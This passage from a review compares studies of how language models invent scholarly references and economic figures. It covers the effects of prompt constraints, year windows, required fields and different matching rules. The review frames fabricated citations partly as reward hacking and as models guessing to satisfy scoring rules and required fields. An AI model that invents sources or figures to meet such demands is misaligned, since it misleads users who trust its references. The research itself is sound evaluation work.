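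The control also counts only formal citations. A model explaining earthquake-resistant design could state an invented failure rate, or describe an experiment that never took place, without naming any source. The control would still record zero, and a reader would have no title to look up.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, made a better comparison by asking the same models the same 900 questions with and without a request for at least two academic citations. The questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. One third were about well-known works, one third about obscure works, and one third about works that do not exist. Naboulsi tested three open base models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and nine post-trained versions of them.

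The outcome was the share of answers with at least one citation that was either fabricated or a real work that does not support the claim. In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised this share from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but these models seldom cited anything. The base version of OLMo 2, for example, gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

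A longer answer has more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for long answers without mentioning sources. In the post-trained models, the rate was 28.4 percentage points higher with the request for citations than with the request for length. This gap was only 12.6 points before Naboulsi corrected some faulty verdicts, so its size depends on how the citations are checked.

Even without a request for references, 67.7% of answers across all twelve models included a citation. Naboulsi's questions were about particular works, so they were more likely to draw citations than general questions would be. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share with a citation to 31.9%.

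Bad citations may have increased because the models gave more references, rather than because each reference became less reliable. Asking for citations raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, and an answer with more references has more chances to include a bad one. The experiment also included no closed or leading models. But it supports the practical part of Naser's conclusion, because the same model is more likely to give a user a false reference when asked for references.

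### Why Naser's rates are both too high and too low

Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range Naser calls "probable real". Another 31% scored from 50 to 64, 4.7% scored from 30 to 49, and the remaining 6.0% bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. If the "probable real" references are counted as real, the overall hallucination rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Haiku 4.5's falls from 56.8% to 22.8%.

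The ranking also changes, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from sixth place to last. Naser attributes this to an unusually large number of near matches, but the counts show the opposite. About half of Kimi's hallucinated references were near matches, compared with 62% for Mistral Small 3, so the looser cut-off accepted a smaller share of them.

Chimeric references can also score as near matches, and Naser's validation suggests that most near matches are not real papers. In a sample of the references counted as hallucinated, only 10.7% were genuine. If the sample is representative, the overall hallucination rate should be about 37% instead of 41.7%.

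Naser describes the headline rates as "conservative upper bounds". They are too high because they include real references, whereas a conservative estimate would err on the low side.

There is also reason to think the rates are too low for references written from memory. The rates for recent and seminal papers were 74.1% and 55.0%, but the overall rate was only 41.7%. No field had a rate above 50.1%, and only one model exceeded 55.0%. An average cannot be lower than both of its parts, so the overall figures must include references outside these two groups.

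The supplied lists probably explain this, since a model that picks five papers from a list of real ones has little opportunity to invent any. In a similar task in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations failed to match a paper it had been shown. The figure for Haiku 4.5, the worst of Naser's ten models, was 0.36%.

If the recent and seminal requests produced equal numbers of references and nearly all the picks from lists were genuine, the picks would have to be about 35% of all references for the overall rate to be 41.7%. Naser's statistics fit this reading. Cramér's *V*, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, would be 0.20 if two equal groups had rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, but Naser reports 0.115. Adding the list picks evenly to both groups narrows the gap and lowers *V* to about 0.125.

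This could also make the two best models look better than they are. The requests from memory called for at least 4,848 references per model (101 topics, two framings, three runs and eight papers), but GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in the whole audit and GPT-5-nano 3,293. They evidently wrote shorter lists from memory, so picks from the supplied lists probably make up a larger share of their totals. Their lead may come partly from this mixture and partly from leaving out uncertain references.

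### Thirteen models that had to fill a list

In *GHOSTCITE* (February 2026), which also includes a study of published papers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They requested "realistic and credible references" and told the models not to return an empty list.

Xu and colleagues checked the titles against DBLP (a computer science bibliography), Google Scholar and the wider web, and rejected any reference whose title was less than about 90% similar to a real one. They rejected 50.3% of the 331,809 references they could extract. They checked 400 of these rejections by hand and confirmed that 392 were correct.

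DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14.2%. GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max had rates between 21% and 24%, while GPT-5 reached 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.5% and Grok 4 Fast 80.0%. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest rate, at 94.9%. Half of the requests had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on through a third-party service, but this made no consistent difference. The average rate was 52.7% with these settings off and 54.8% with them on.

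GPT-5's rate with the settings off was 42.5%, nearly four times the 11.4% that Naser found for GPT-5-mini. The smaller model is unlikely to know the literature better. GPT-5-mini could give fewer references, and some of them came from lists of real papers, whereas GPT-5 had to supply a fixed number from memory.

### Recent papers and unfamiliar topics

Both benchmarks suggest that models fabricate more when their training data contains little of the relevant literature. Naser points out that AI researchers publish many papers openly online, while structural engineers mostly publish in subscription journals. The genuine references in the audit were also disproportionately to well-known work. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 across the models, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the four fields. Between 77% and 92% were open access, while only about half of the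 published literature is.

Xu and colleagues found even larger differences within computer science. The average fabrication rate was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the category "other computer science".

Familiarity alone does not explain these differences. The rate for artificial intelligence was 57.3%, although few subjects are likely to be better covered in training data. Each prompt named a representative paper for its field, and Grok 4 Fast built most of its artificial intelligence references by combining parts of that example. All of them failed the check.

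Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied topic familiarity within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depressive disorder, widely known and heavily researched; binge eating disorder, less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, the least familiar. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 citations. They checked the references by hand using much the same rule as Walters and Wilder.

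| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was clearly lower for depression than for the other two disorders, which supports the familiarity explanation. The evidence on specialised requests is weaker, because their rate was significantly higher only for binge eating disorder and was lower for body dysmorphic disorder.

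Each cell in the table comes from a single answer, so one unlucky review could account for much of the difference between two cells. The references within an answer are not independent, because a model that has started to invent studies on a subject may well continue. Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated and 64 were real but contained errors. Together these 99 make up 56% of the total, which is lower than the "nearly two-thirds" in the researchers' summary.

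The evidence on recency is stronger. When Naser changed "most important" to "recent" but kept the same topics, the fabrication rate rose by 19 points. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Most of their models came out between April and September 2025, so the training data would have contained few papers from that year.

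The two results measure slightly different things. Xu and colleagues let the models choose the years, and a model may attach a recent year to an invented title because recent years are common in reference lists. Naser changed the request to ask for recent work, so the increase is easier to attribute to that change. Many papers from 2020–2025 appeared well before the models' training cutoffs, so missing data after the cutoff cannot explain the whole increase. It probably also matters that newer papers are mentioned less often.

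### Models that decline

Most of these prompts pressed the model for a full list. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for only one reference at a time. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. They ran the models without web search in April and July 2026, looked up the titles in four indexes, and reviewed the candidate matches by hand.

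Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of requests, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on that second measure, since it fabricated 13.0% of its responses and almost never declined. Which model is safer depends on what the user does after a refusal. Someone who then searches a library catalogue is better off with Opus 4.8, which produced fewer fabricated references per request.

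Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest fabrication rate, at 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%, compared with 55.4% for all 26. However, Topaz and colleagues note that newer models may benefit from more recent training data.

The models were also better at finding a real paper than at describing it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of their responses, but Opus 4.6 got the journal, year and authors all right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. Typically, a model named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors. These are metadata errors, so they do not affect the fabrication rate.

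The distinction greatly affects the results Seifi and Seyfi (2026) report in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. On 10 March 2026, they asked three chatbots, with search disabled, for exactly ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two specialists graded the references without knowing which model had written them.

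| Model | Fabricated | Any inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 69% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 73% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 look about equally unreliable when any mistake in a reference counts. Grok-4 cited non-existent works almost twice as often as GPT-5.3, but the difference was not statistically significant with 100 references per model.

### Why the ranges cannot be averaged

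These results don't support a single figure for how often language models fabricate references, because the tests differ in almost every respect that affects the rate. Another example is *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, from July 2026, which put questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to the default version of the chatbot.

| Test | What the models had to supply | What counts as fabricated | Rate |
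|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | A paper with at least 5 sources | No close match on title and authors | 18–55% |
| Linardon and colleagues | A review with at least 20 citations | No close match on title and authors | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references | Title less than 90% similar | 14–95% |
| Naser | At least 8 papers, or 5 from a list | Score below 80 | 11–57% |
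| Seifi and Seyfi | Exactly 10 references from 2020 or later | Experts found no such work | 8–50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference | No matching title after manual review | 10–98% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | References for guideline questions | Fabricated reference, as distinct from wrong details | 7% |

The ends of a range depend on which models the researchers included. Without Ministral 3B, the top of Topaz and colleagues' range would be lower, even though the results for the other 25 models would be the same. The midpoint of the range in *GHOSTCITE*, about 55%, is a poor estimate of the rate for either DeepSeek V3.1 or Hunyuan-A13B.

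Even the same model can have very different rates across studies. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 28.9% in Naser's audit and 14.7% in *GHOSTCITE* with search off. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 33.5% to 44.2%, so no single correction would convert one set of results into the other. The more lenient title matching in *GHOSTCITE* should lower the rates, while the fixed number of references should raise them, and the balance may differ between models. The gap is wider for GPT-4o mini, which had a rate of 45.3% in Naser's audit but fabricated only 7.9% of 2,556 references in an earlier orthopaedic test that *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* cites for comparison.

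Even within one audit, a comparison between groups of models can depend on how the rates are averaged. Naser pools all the references in each group and gets 41.3% for models with openly available weights and 42.3% for closed ones. Averaging the five models in each group equally gives 41.5% and 37.1%, which makes the closed group look better. The two GPT-5 models have the lowest rates but also gave the fewest references, so they count for less in the pooled figure. Both methods are valid, but pooling gives the rate for a reference drawn at random from the audit, while equal averaging gives the expected rate for a model drawn at random.

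Comparisons within a single test are more reliable because the request and the matching rule stay the same. In both Naser's audit and the biomedical test, for instance, small models did worse than larger ones from the same developer. To estimate the risk for a particular request, a user can look for a test with a similar model, field and prompt.

### Models from the second half of 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how often models released since July fabricate scholarly references. The most recent broad comparison is by Topaz and colleagues, and the newest model they tested dates from May.

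The nearest substitute is a study of Thai law, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave models questions from court decisions and asked for a verdict, the reasoning and the relevant sections of the statutes. When the models answered from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%.

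Most of these rates are far below any of those for journal articles, but a statute section is easier to guess. Sections have consecutive numbers, so a wrong number often belongs to another real section, whereas a guessed title hardly ever belongs to a real paper. A real section can also have nothing to do with the case. Opus 5.5 invented very few sections but had a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience, so its record on statutes is a poor guide to what it would do when asked for an obscure journal article.

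## What happens when the request sets years, counts and formats

People who ask for references often add conditions, such as only papers since 2020, exactly five sources, or a DOI for every entry. In an experiment published in March 2026, Zhao and colleagues put the same questions to the same closed-book models under five sets of conditions and counted how many of the references existed.

The study used 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", 24 from each of six areas: computing, natural sciences, medicine, social sciences, humanities and interdisciplinary topics. Some questions included a few keywords as hints, but none named a paper. The models were Claude Sonnet (only the replication files give the exact version), GPT-4o and two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

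### Five versions of each question

| Condition | What the prompt asked for | References |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One academic paragraph with a reference list | 5 |
| Year window | The same, with every reference from a given range of years | 5 |
| Survey | A synthesis of related work in three or four categories | 8 |
| Non-disclosure | The baseline, without claiming access to memorised training documents | 5 |
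| Combined | All three constraints together | 8 |

Every year window ended in 2025, and the median window covered five years. The non-disclosure condition imitates a rule that companies may set for commercial writing assistants.

Even the baseline asks for an exact number of references and for fixed fields, including title, authors, venue, year and DOI. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding constraints to an already demanding request. No condition makes citations optional.

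Across 2,880 answers, the prompts requested 17,856 references and the models gave 17,443, or 98%. The models rarely gave shorter lists in response to harder requests, which fits the incentive to guess under common scoring rules.

### Existing, unresolved or fabricated

A program looked for each reference in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, by DOI or by title, and scored the closest match:

score = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

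The letters stand for title, authors, year and venue, and a year that is off by one earns half the points for *y*. A citation that scores at least 0.85 is classed as existing, and one that scores from 0.60 up to 0.85 is classed as unresolved. A citation with a lower score or no match at all is classed as fabricated.

Some invented cases show what ends up in the middle category:

| Reference | Calculation | Score | Label |
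|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, year wrong by three | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.05 | 0.85 | Existing |
| Real paper, year and venue both wrong | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0 + 0 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| Real title, invented authors | 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| Altered title (*t* = 0.8), invented authors | 0.48 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 | 0.68 | Unresolved |
| Invented paper, half the title matches | 0.30 + 0 + 0.15 + 0 | 0.45 | Fabricated |

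The formula gives the second and third references the same score, although one cites a real paper with metadata errors and the other lists authors who never wrote such a paper.

### Right years, missing papers

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of references labelled existing and the second is the percentage labelled fabricated. The rest were unresolved.

| Model | Baseline | Year window | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
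|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 / 15.7 | 11.9 / 34.7 | 47.5 / 16.1 | 34.9 / 16.5 | 10.6 / 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 / 28.1 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 0.5 / 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 / 36.9 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 0.8 / 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 / 44.2 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 41.0 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

The year window lowered the share of existing references more than any other single constraint. The share fell by 26 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 22 for GPT-4o. It fell by only 6 and 8 points for the open models because their shares were already low. In proportion, Claude Sonnet lost 69% of its existing share, Llama and Qwen 84% each, and GPT-4o 92%.

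Almost every reference still had a year within the requested range. Of the 720 references GPT-4o gave in this condition, about one fell outside the range, but only about 14 matched a real publication closely enough to count as existing. Of Claude Sonnet's 720, about 11 fell outside the range and 86 counted as existing.

A program that only checks whether the year the model wrote falls within the requested range would pass nearly everything, because a model can write an acceptable year after any title. To be useful, the program would have to find the publication in a database and compare the year recorded there with the requested range, and that search would already reveal whether the publication exists.

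Format checks fail for the same reason. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the bad references by hand, they found real journals paired with titles those journals never published, and surnames from the right field combined into teams that wrote no such paper. Other entries had a correctly formatted but invalid DOI, or a title that closely paraphrased a real one. Each part of these references looks normal by itself. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 returned valid JSON (a structured format that programs can read) 100% of the time but fabricated 22% of its references. Grok 4 Fast returned valid JSON 99% of the time but fabricated 80%.

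A window might have this effect for at least two reasons: it excludes the older, famous papers that models recall best, and it directs the request to years that the training data cover thinly or not at all. GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024, so part of a window ending in 2025 probably lies beyond its training cutoff. Because no window ended earlier, the experiment cannot separate the effect of recency from the effect of having any window. A window from 1995 to 2000 would have been a useful control. The year-by-year results from Xu and colleagues suggest that recency matters most, and even Naser's milder change from "seminal" to "recent" raised the fabrication rate.

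The choice of model still mattered more than the year window in some comparisons. Claude Sonnet with a year window gave a larger share of real references than either open model without one. But the open models were probably much smaller than the other two, so this is weak evidence about open models in general.

### More references, and sometimes better ones

The survey prompt was the exception to the general decline. Claude Sonnet's share of existing references rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while its fabricated share hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had enough real references in memory to fill the longer list. Surveys also tend to cite the standard works in each category, which a model is most likely to know. The results fit this second explanation, because the improvement disappeared in the combined condition, where the date window excluded older work.

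By contrast, Qwen fell from 9.0% to 2.0% and had the highest fabricated share in the experiment. GPT-4o's small decline could have been due to chance.

A prompt can lower the share of references that are fabricated and still increase the number of fabrications per answer. Claude Sonnet's average answer contained 1.9 existing references and 0.8 fabricated ones at baseline, compared with 3.8 and 1.3 under the survey prompt. A student looking for leads gets twice as many real papers to read, but someone who pastes the whole list into an essay also submits more invented ones.

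The survey condition changed both the number of references and the structure of the answer, so it does not isolate the effect of the count. Xu and colleagues varied only the count, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references, and found no consistent effect on the fabrication rate. Naboulsi counted answers with at least one bad citation, and mainly measured how much more a request for citations affected post-trained models than base models. With three models added to the original twelve, the odds ratio for this difference was 6.75, which fell to 2.28 after adjustment for the number of citations per answer. Longer lists therefore explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

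Comparisons between products are less conclusive. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of agents that search the web and write reports, found that providers whose models cited more had lower factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 77%, while the OpenAI models, which cited the most, scored 39–59%. These products differ in much more than how much they cite, so the comparison cannot show that asking one of them for fewer citations would improve its accuracy.

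### Combining the constraints

When the prompt included all three constraints, GPT-4o produced about five real references out of roughly 1,060, and Qwen produced about one out of 1,090. Zhao and colleagues call this the worst condition, and all four models had their lowest share of real references under it.

Most of the decline came from the year window, though. Adding the other two constraints lowered the share of citations that were real only from 11.9% to 10.6% for Claude Sonnet, well within the margin of error, and from 1.9% to 0.5% for GPT-4o. Llama fabricated a slightly smaller share with all three constraints than with the window alone.

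The non-disclosure rule, which tells models not to claim access to training documents, had a small effect by itself, and part of that effect may come from the measurement. Models given this rule left out more DOIs; the share of Llama's references with a DOI fell by 11 percentage points. Without a DOI, the program has to find the paper by its title, so it confirms fewer references even if the same number are real. For Claude Sonnet and Qwen, the change in the share of references confirmed to exist was too small to distinguish from chance.

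### How many unresolved references are fabricated

The program left between 36% and 61% of references in each cell unresolved, so the true fabrication rate depends heavily on how many of those were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. Of the 35 that the program had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and the researchers could not classify the other 15.

If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet's baseline references, where 46.2% were unresolved, its fabricated share becomes

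0.157 + 0.462 × 16/35 = 0.368

or about 37% instead of 15.7%. The same calculation for the year window gives:

| Model and condition | Fabricated, as labelled | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, baseline | 15.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet, year window | 34.7% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 28.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o, year window | 45.1% | 69.3% |

The window still raises the fabrication rate for both models, and Zhao and colleagues report that reassignment does not change the direction of any of their constraint effects. The rates themselves are much less certain. A sample of 35 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 62% for the share of unresolved references that are fabricated, so Claude Sonnet's baseline rate could be anywhere from 30% to 44%. The hand check found that 4 of the 33 references labelled fabricated were not clearly fabricated, and allowing for this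 lowers the estimate from 37% to 35%.

The reassignment also assumes that unresolved references are alike in every condition, which seems unlikely. Claude Sonnet gave many real references at baseline, so more of its unresolved ones there may be real papers with the wrong details. Under a recent year window, more of them are probably invented. In that case, the baseline figure of 37% is too high, the year-window figure of 59% is too low, and the window increased fabrication by more than the table shows.

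### A field that has to contain something

Required fields may encourage fabrication, although the clearest evidence comes from a task that didn't involve references. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions that the supplied material could not answer. One question was about the sentiment of replies to a viral post that showed 12,400 likes but no replies. GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing data 98% of the time when it answered in prose, but it invented an answer in all 40 attempts when it had to fill a required sentiment field in JSON.

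Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time a field was required. Adding "insufficient evidence" as an allowed value helped only the leading models, and none of the nine open models used it. Four of six models filled in the required field even when directly instructed not to infer sentiment.

Requests for references often have the same structure. The prompt that Xu and colleagues used required a title, authors, a venue and a year for every entry and demanded "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies". A model that could recall only seven of the ten papers had no permitted way to say that three were missing. Nobody appears to have compared this format with free text for references, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the non-disclosure condition, models often omitted the DOI or replaced it with "n/a", but a reference without a DOI still looks complete, unlike one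 without a title.

### Fewer false references, or fewer errors?

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found that asking for fewer references, or none, may partly replace one kind of error with another. They used Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot to generate 36 academic-style documents under different prompting constraints, then checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter citation requirements went with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported conceptual claims.

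Thirty-six documents is a small sample for four systems because an even split gives only nine each, spread over several kinds of prompt. "Invalid or inconsistent" also covers more than fabrication, so stricter rules may have increased metadata errors as well as invented works. The models in both experiments are also old. Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1 date from November 2025, while GPT-4o, which both experiments included, and the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2024. Current models may respond to constraints differently, and their absolute error rates are probably lower.

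Davis and Mahmoud conclude that hallucination depends on the structure of the task as well as the difficulty of the topic. The larger experiment supports this, because its topics stayed the same while the constraints changed. It also suggests that "strictness" is too broad a description, since the survey prompt was more demanding than the baseline yet improved Claude Sonnet's references.

Whether dropping the demand reduces error depends on whether the claim attached to the false reference is true. Suppose a model writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites a study that does not exist. Removing the citation removes the error, because the sentence is true. If the model instead invents a finding along with the study, removing the citation leaves the invented finding in the text, even though the rate of fabricated citations falls to zero here too.

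Naboulsi's much larger experiment does not show how often each case occurs, because it counted any answer without citations as free of fabrication, whatever else the answer contained. It was also meant to record real works cited for claims they do not support, but the final data contained no such cases, so the published rates cover only fabricated citations. Removing the explicit demand did not eliminate false references, however. When the prompt asked for a long answer and did not mention sources, about 45% of the post-trained models' answers still contained a fabricated citation.

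A request can also ask for sources but let the model abstain. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 20 requests at each of two reasoning settings. When the prompt required exactly three DOIs, the model complied in 7 of 20 cases at one setting and 5 of 20 at the other, and many of its answers hedged. When the prompt allowed up to three DOIs or a statement of uncertainty, nearly three quarters of the answers gave no DOI and expressed uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues scored only the form of the answers, so the share of valid DOIs is unknown in both conditions. Still, an explicit "I'm not sure" gives the reader a reason to look for a source elsewhere, which a fluent paragraph without citations does not.

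## Requests for economic statistics and recent figures

Language models invent statistics as well as references, but there is less evidence on statistics. Most tests cover only a few models. They also count every wrong number as an error, so they don't show whether the model made the number up or took a real one from the wrong table. Official statistics are the easiest case to study because an agency has published the correct value.

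### Four American series from memory

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the quarterly values of four US series since the 1940s. They used the June 2024 model without web search, asked for each value ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

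| Series | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Inflation (change in consumer prices over four quarters) | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Real GDP growth (annual rate) | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth (annual rate) | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment rates almost exactly, but its typical error for GDP growth was about a percentage point even in the 2010s. Part of the reason is that unemployment changes slowly, so a value from a neighbouring quarter is nearly right, whereas GDP growth can swing by several points between quarters. The model tracked recessions and recoveries but missed many of these swings. The economy was also more volatile in the earlier decades, so the larger errors for those years do not necessarily reflect weaker recall.

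Users normally ask once instead of averaging ten answers. For GDP, the answers for a given quarter had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a single answer would tend to be further off than the table suggests.

Early versions of the prompt produced many ranges and non-answers, so Crane and colleagues told the model always to give one number and to estimate if it was unsure. The model then supplied values up to 2027, although its training data ended in April 2024. The experiment therefore measures what the model could recall, not how often it would invent a figure if it could decline to answer.

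Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoffs. Crane and colleagues, who found less accurate recall in their own test, suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the gap. No one appears to have repeated either test on the leading models of late 2026, which differ widely in how often they guess.

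### How a figure differs from a reference

A statistic has no title to search for, and a number such as "2.3%" appears in many documents. Someone checking it first has to work out which country, series, unit and period the figure refers to, and then find the right table.

A guessed number is sometimes right by luck, unlike a guessed title. If a country's unemployment rate has stayed between 3.5% and 5.0%, it has only 16 possible values to one decimal place, and a model that picks one at random will be right about 6% of the time.

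Wrong figures that are close to the real ones also look right. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for checking numbers automatically, gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure was 5.7%. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a presentation at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes an AI-generated debt figure of 117.1. That number falls between the figures for net debt (97.594) and gross debt (123.256) in the IMF's own tables.

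Agencies also revise their figures, whereas a publication's details rarely change. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), each quarterly value of US real GDP is revised 10.3 times on average, and 99.1% of the values have changed at least once. A chatbot's answer may not indicate which version it uses. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that an AI system can drop the reference period or a note about revisions when it passes on an official figure.

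### One quarter with three releases

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an advance estimate of each quarter's GDP, followed by a second and a third estimate. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that preserves these successive versions. For the first quarter of 2024, the Bureau reported growth at an annual rate of 1.6% in April, 1.3% in May and 1.4% in June, and later annual updates changed the figure again. Suppose a user asks how fast the US economy grew in that quarter:

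| Answer | What it matches |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | The first release |
| 1.3% | The second estimate |
| 1.4% | The third estimate |
| 0.4% | The first release as growth over one quarter, without converting it to an annual rate |
| 1.5% | None of the three releases |

The first four answers have a basis in official data, although only a careful reader would see that 1.6% and 0.4% describe the same growth. The fifth is plausible but wrong. A grader who accepts answers within 0.1 percentage points would mark it correct against either the first or the third release. If the same grader used the first release as the correct value, they would reject the Bureau's own figures from May and June.

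Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have produced blends of this kind. Crane and colleagues asked it for the fully revised growth rate in each quarter and compared its answers for 1980–2019 with the published values. The weighted average that best predicted its answers was

answer ≈ 0.41 × first release + 0.59 × revised value

When Crane and colleagues asked for the first release instead, the weights were 0.66 and 0.34. The wording of the request therefore shifted the answer towards the right version, but the answer still mixed the two. They point out that training texts often discuss GDP without a clear date, so a model cannot always identify which version a text refers to.

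Applying the first pair of weights to 1.6% and 1.4% gives 1.48%, or 1.5% after rounding. This calculation only illustrates the pattern, because the weights describe an average over 160 quarters and the third estimate is not the final revision. A blended figure resembles a chimeric reference because it combines real figures into one that no agency published.

The researchers also checked whether the model blended data from neighbouring quarters. Its errors were related to surprises in the following quarter's growth, even when they instructed it to ignore later data. However, the relationship appeared only after they controlled for other growth figures and forecasts, and they call the evidence preliminary.

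### The latest figure

Models fabricate more references to recent papers, and they also recall recent statistics less accurately. For most of the four series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error roughly doubled over the year before its training cutoff. The sample is small, but the increase has a likely explanation. News reports cover a figure immediately, while books and academic papers that discuss it appear months or years later.

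To give the latest figure, a model also has to know which release is the latest. Crane and colleagues told the model to imagine that it was 5 pm on a given day and asked which period the most recent release covered. They repeated this for 13 monthly US indicators on every day for 60 weeks, starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a release that had not yet come out. For any single indicator, this happened on fewer than 7% of days.

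The opposite mistake, naming an outdated release, was more common. Some of the model's responses gave caution as the reason, so the researchers told it to name a new release if it was at least 51% sure. Accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices, where the model more often named releases that did not exist yet.

A model that can't look up data can only extrapolate figures from after its training cutoff. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them "largely inaccurate and stale". ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, possibly because its training data already included the results.

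Web search can fill this gap for the most widely reported figures. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four search-augmented models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate 16 US indicators every hour before the official figures were released. As a check, they kept asking for five days after release, and the models' answers moved to the official value.

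Before the release, the models were about as accurate overall as professional forecasters. So if a user asks for a figure the day before its release and the model does not label its answer as a forecast, the number will look right, and the user will have trouble noticing that no agency has published it.

### What chatbots return when asked for official tables

In March 2026 the IMF published a test of general chatbots, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues' *StatGPT* (2026). The prompt asked for the growth rates of the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes these results for ChatGPT:

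| Setting | Prompts | Correct |
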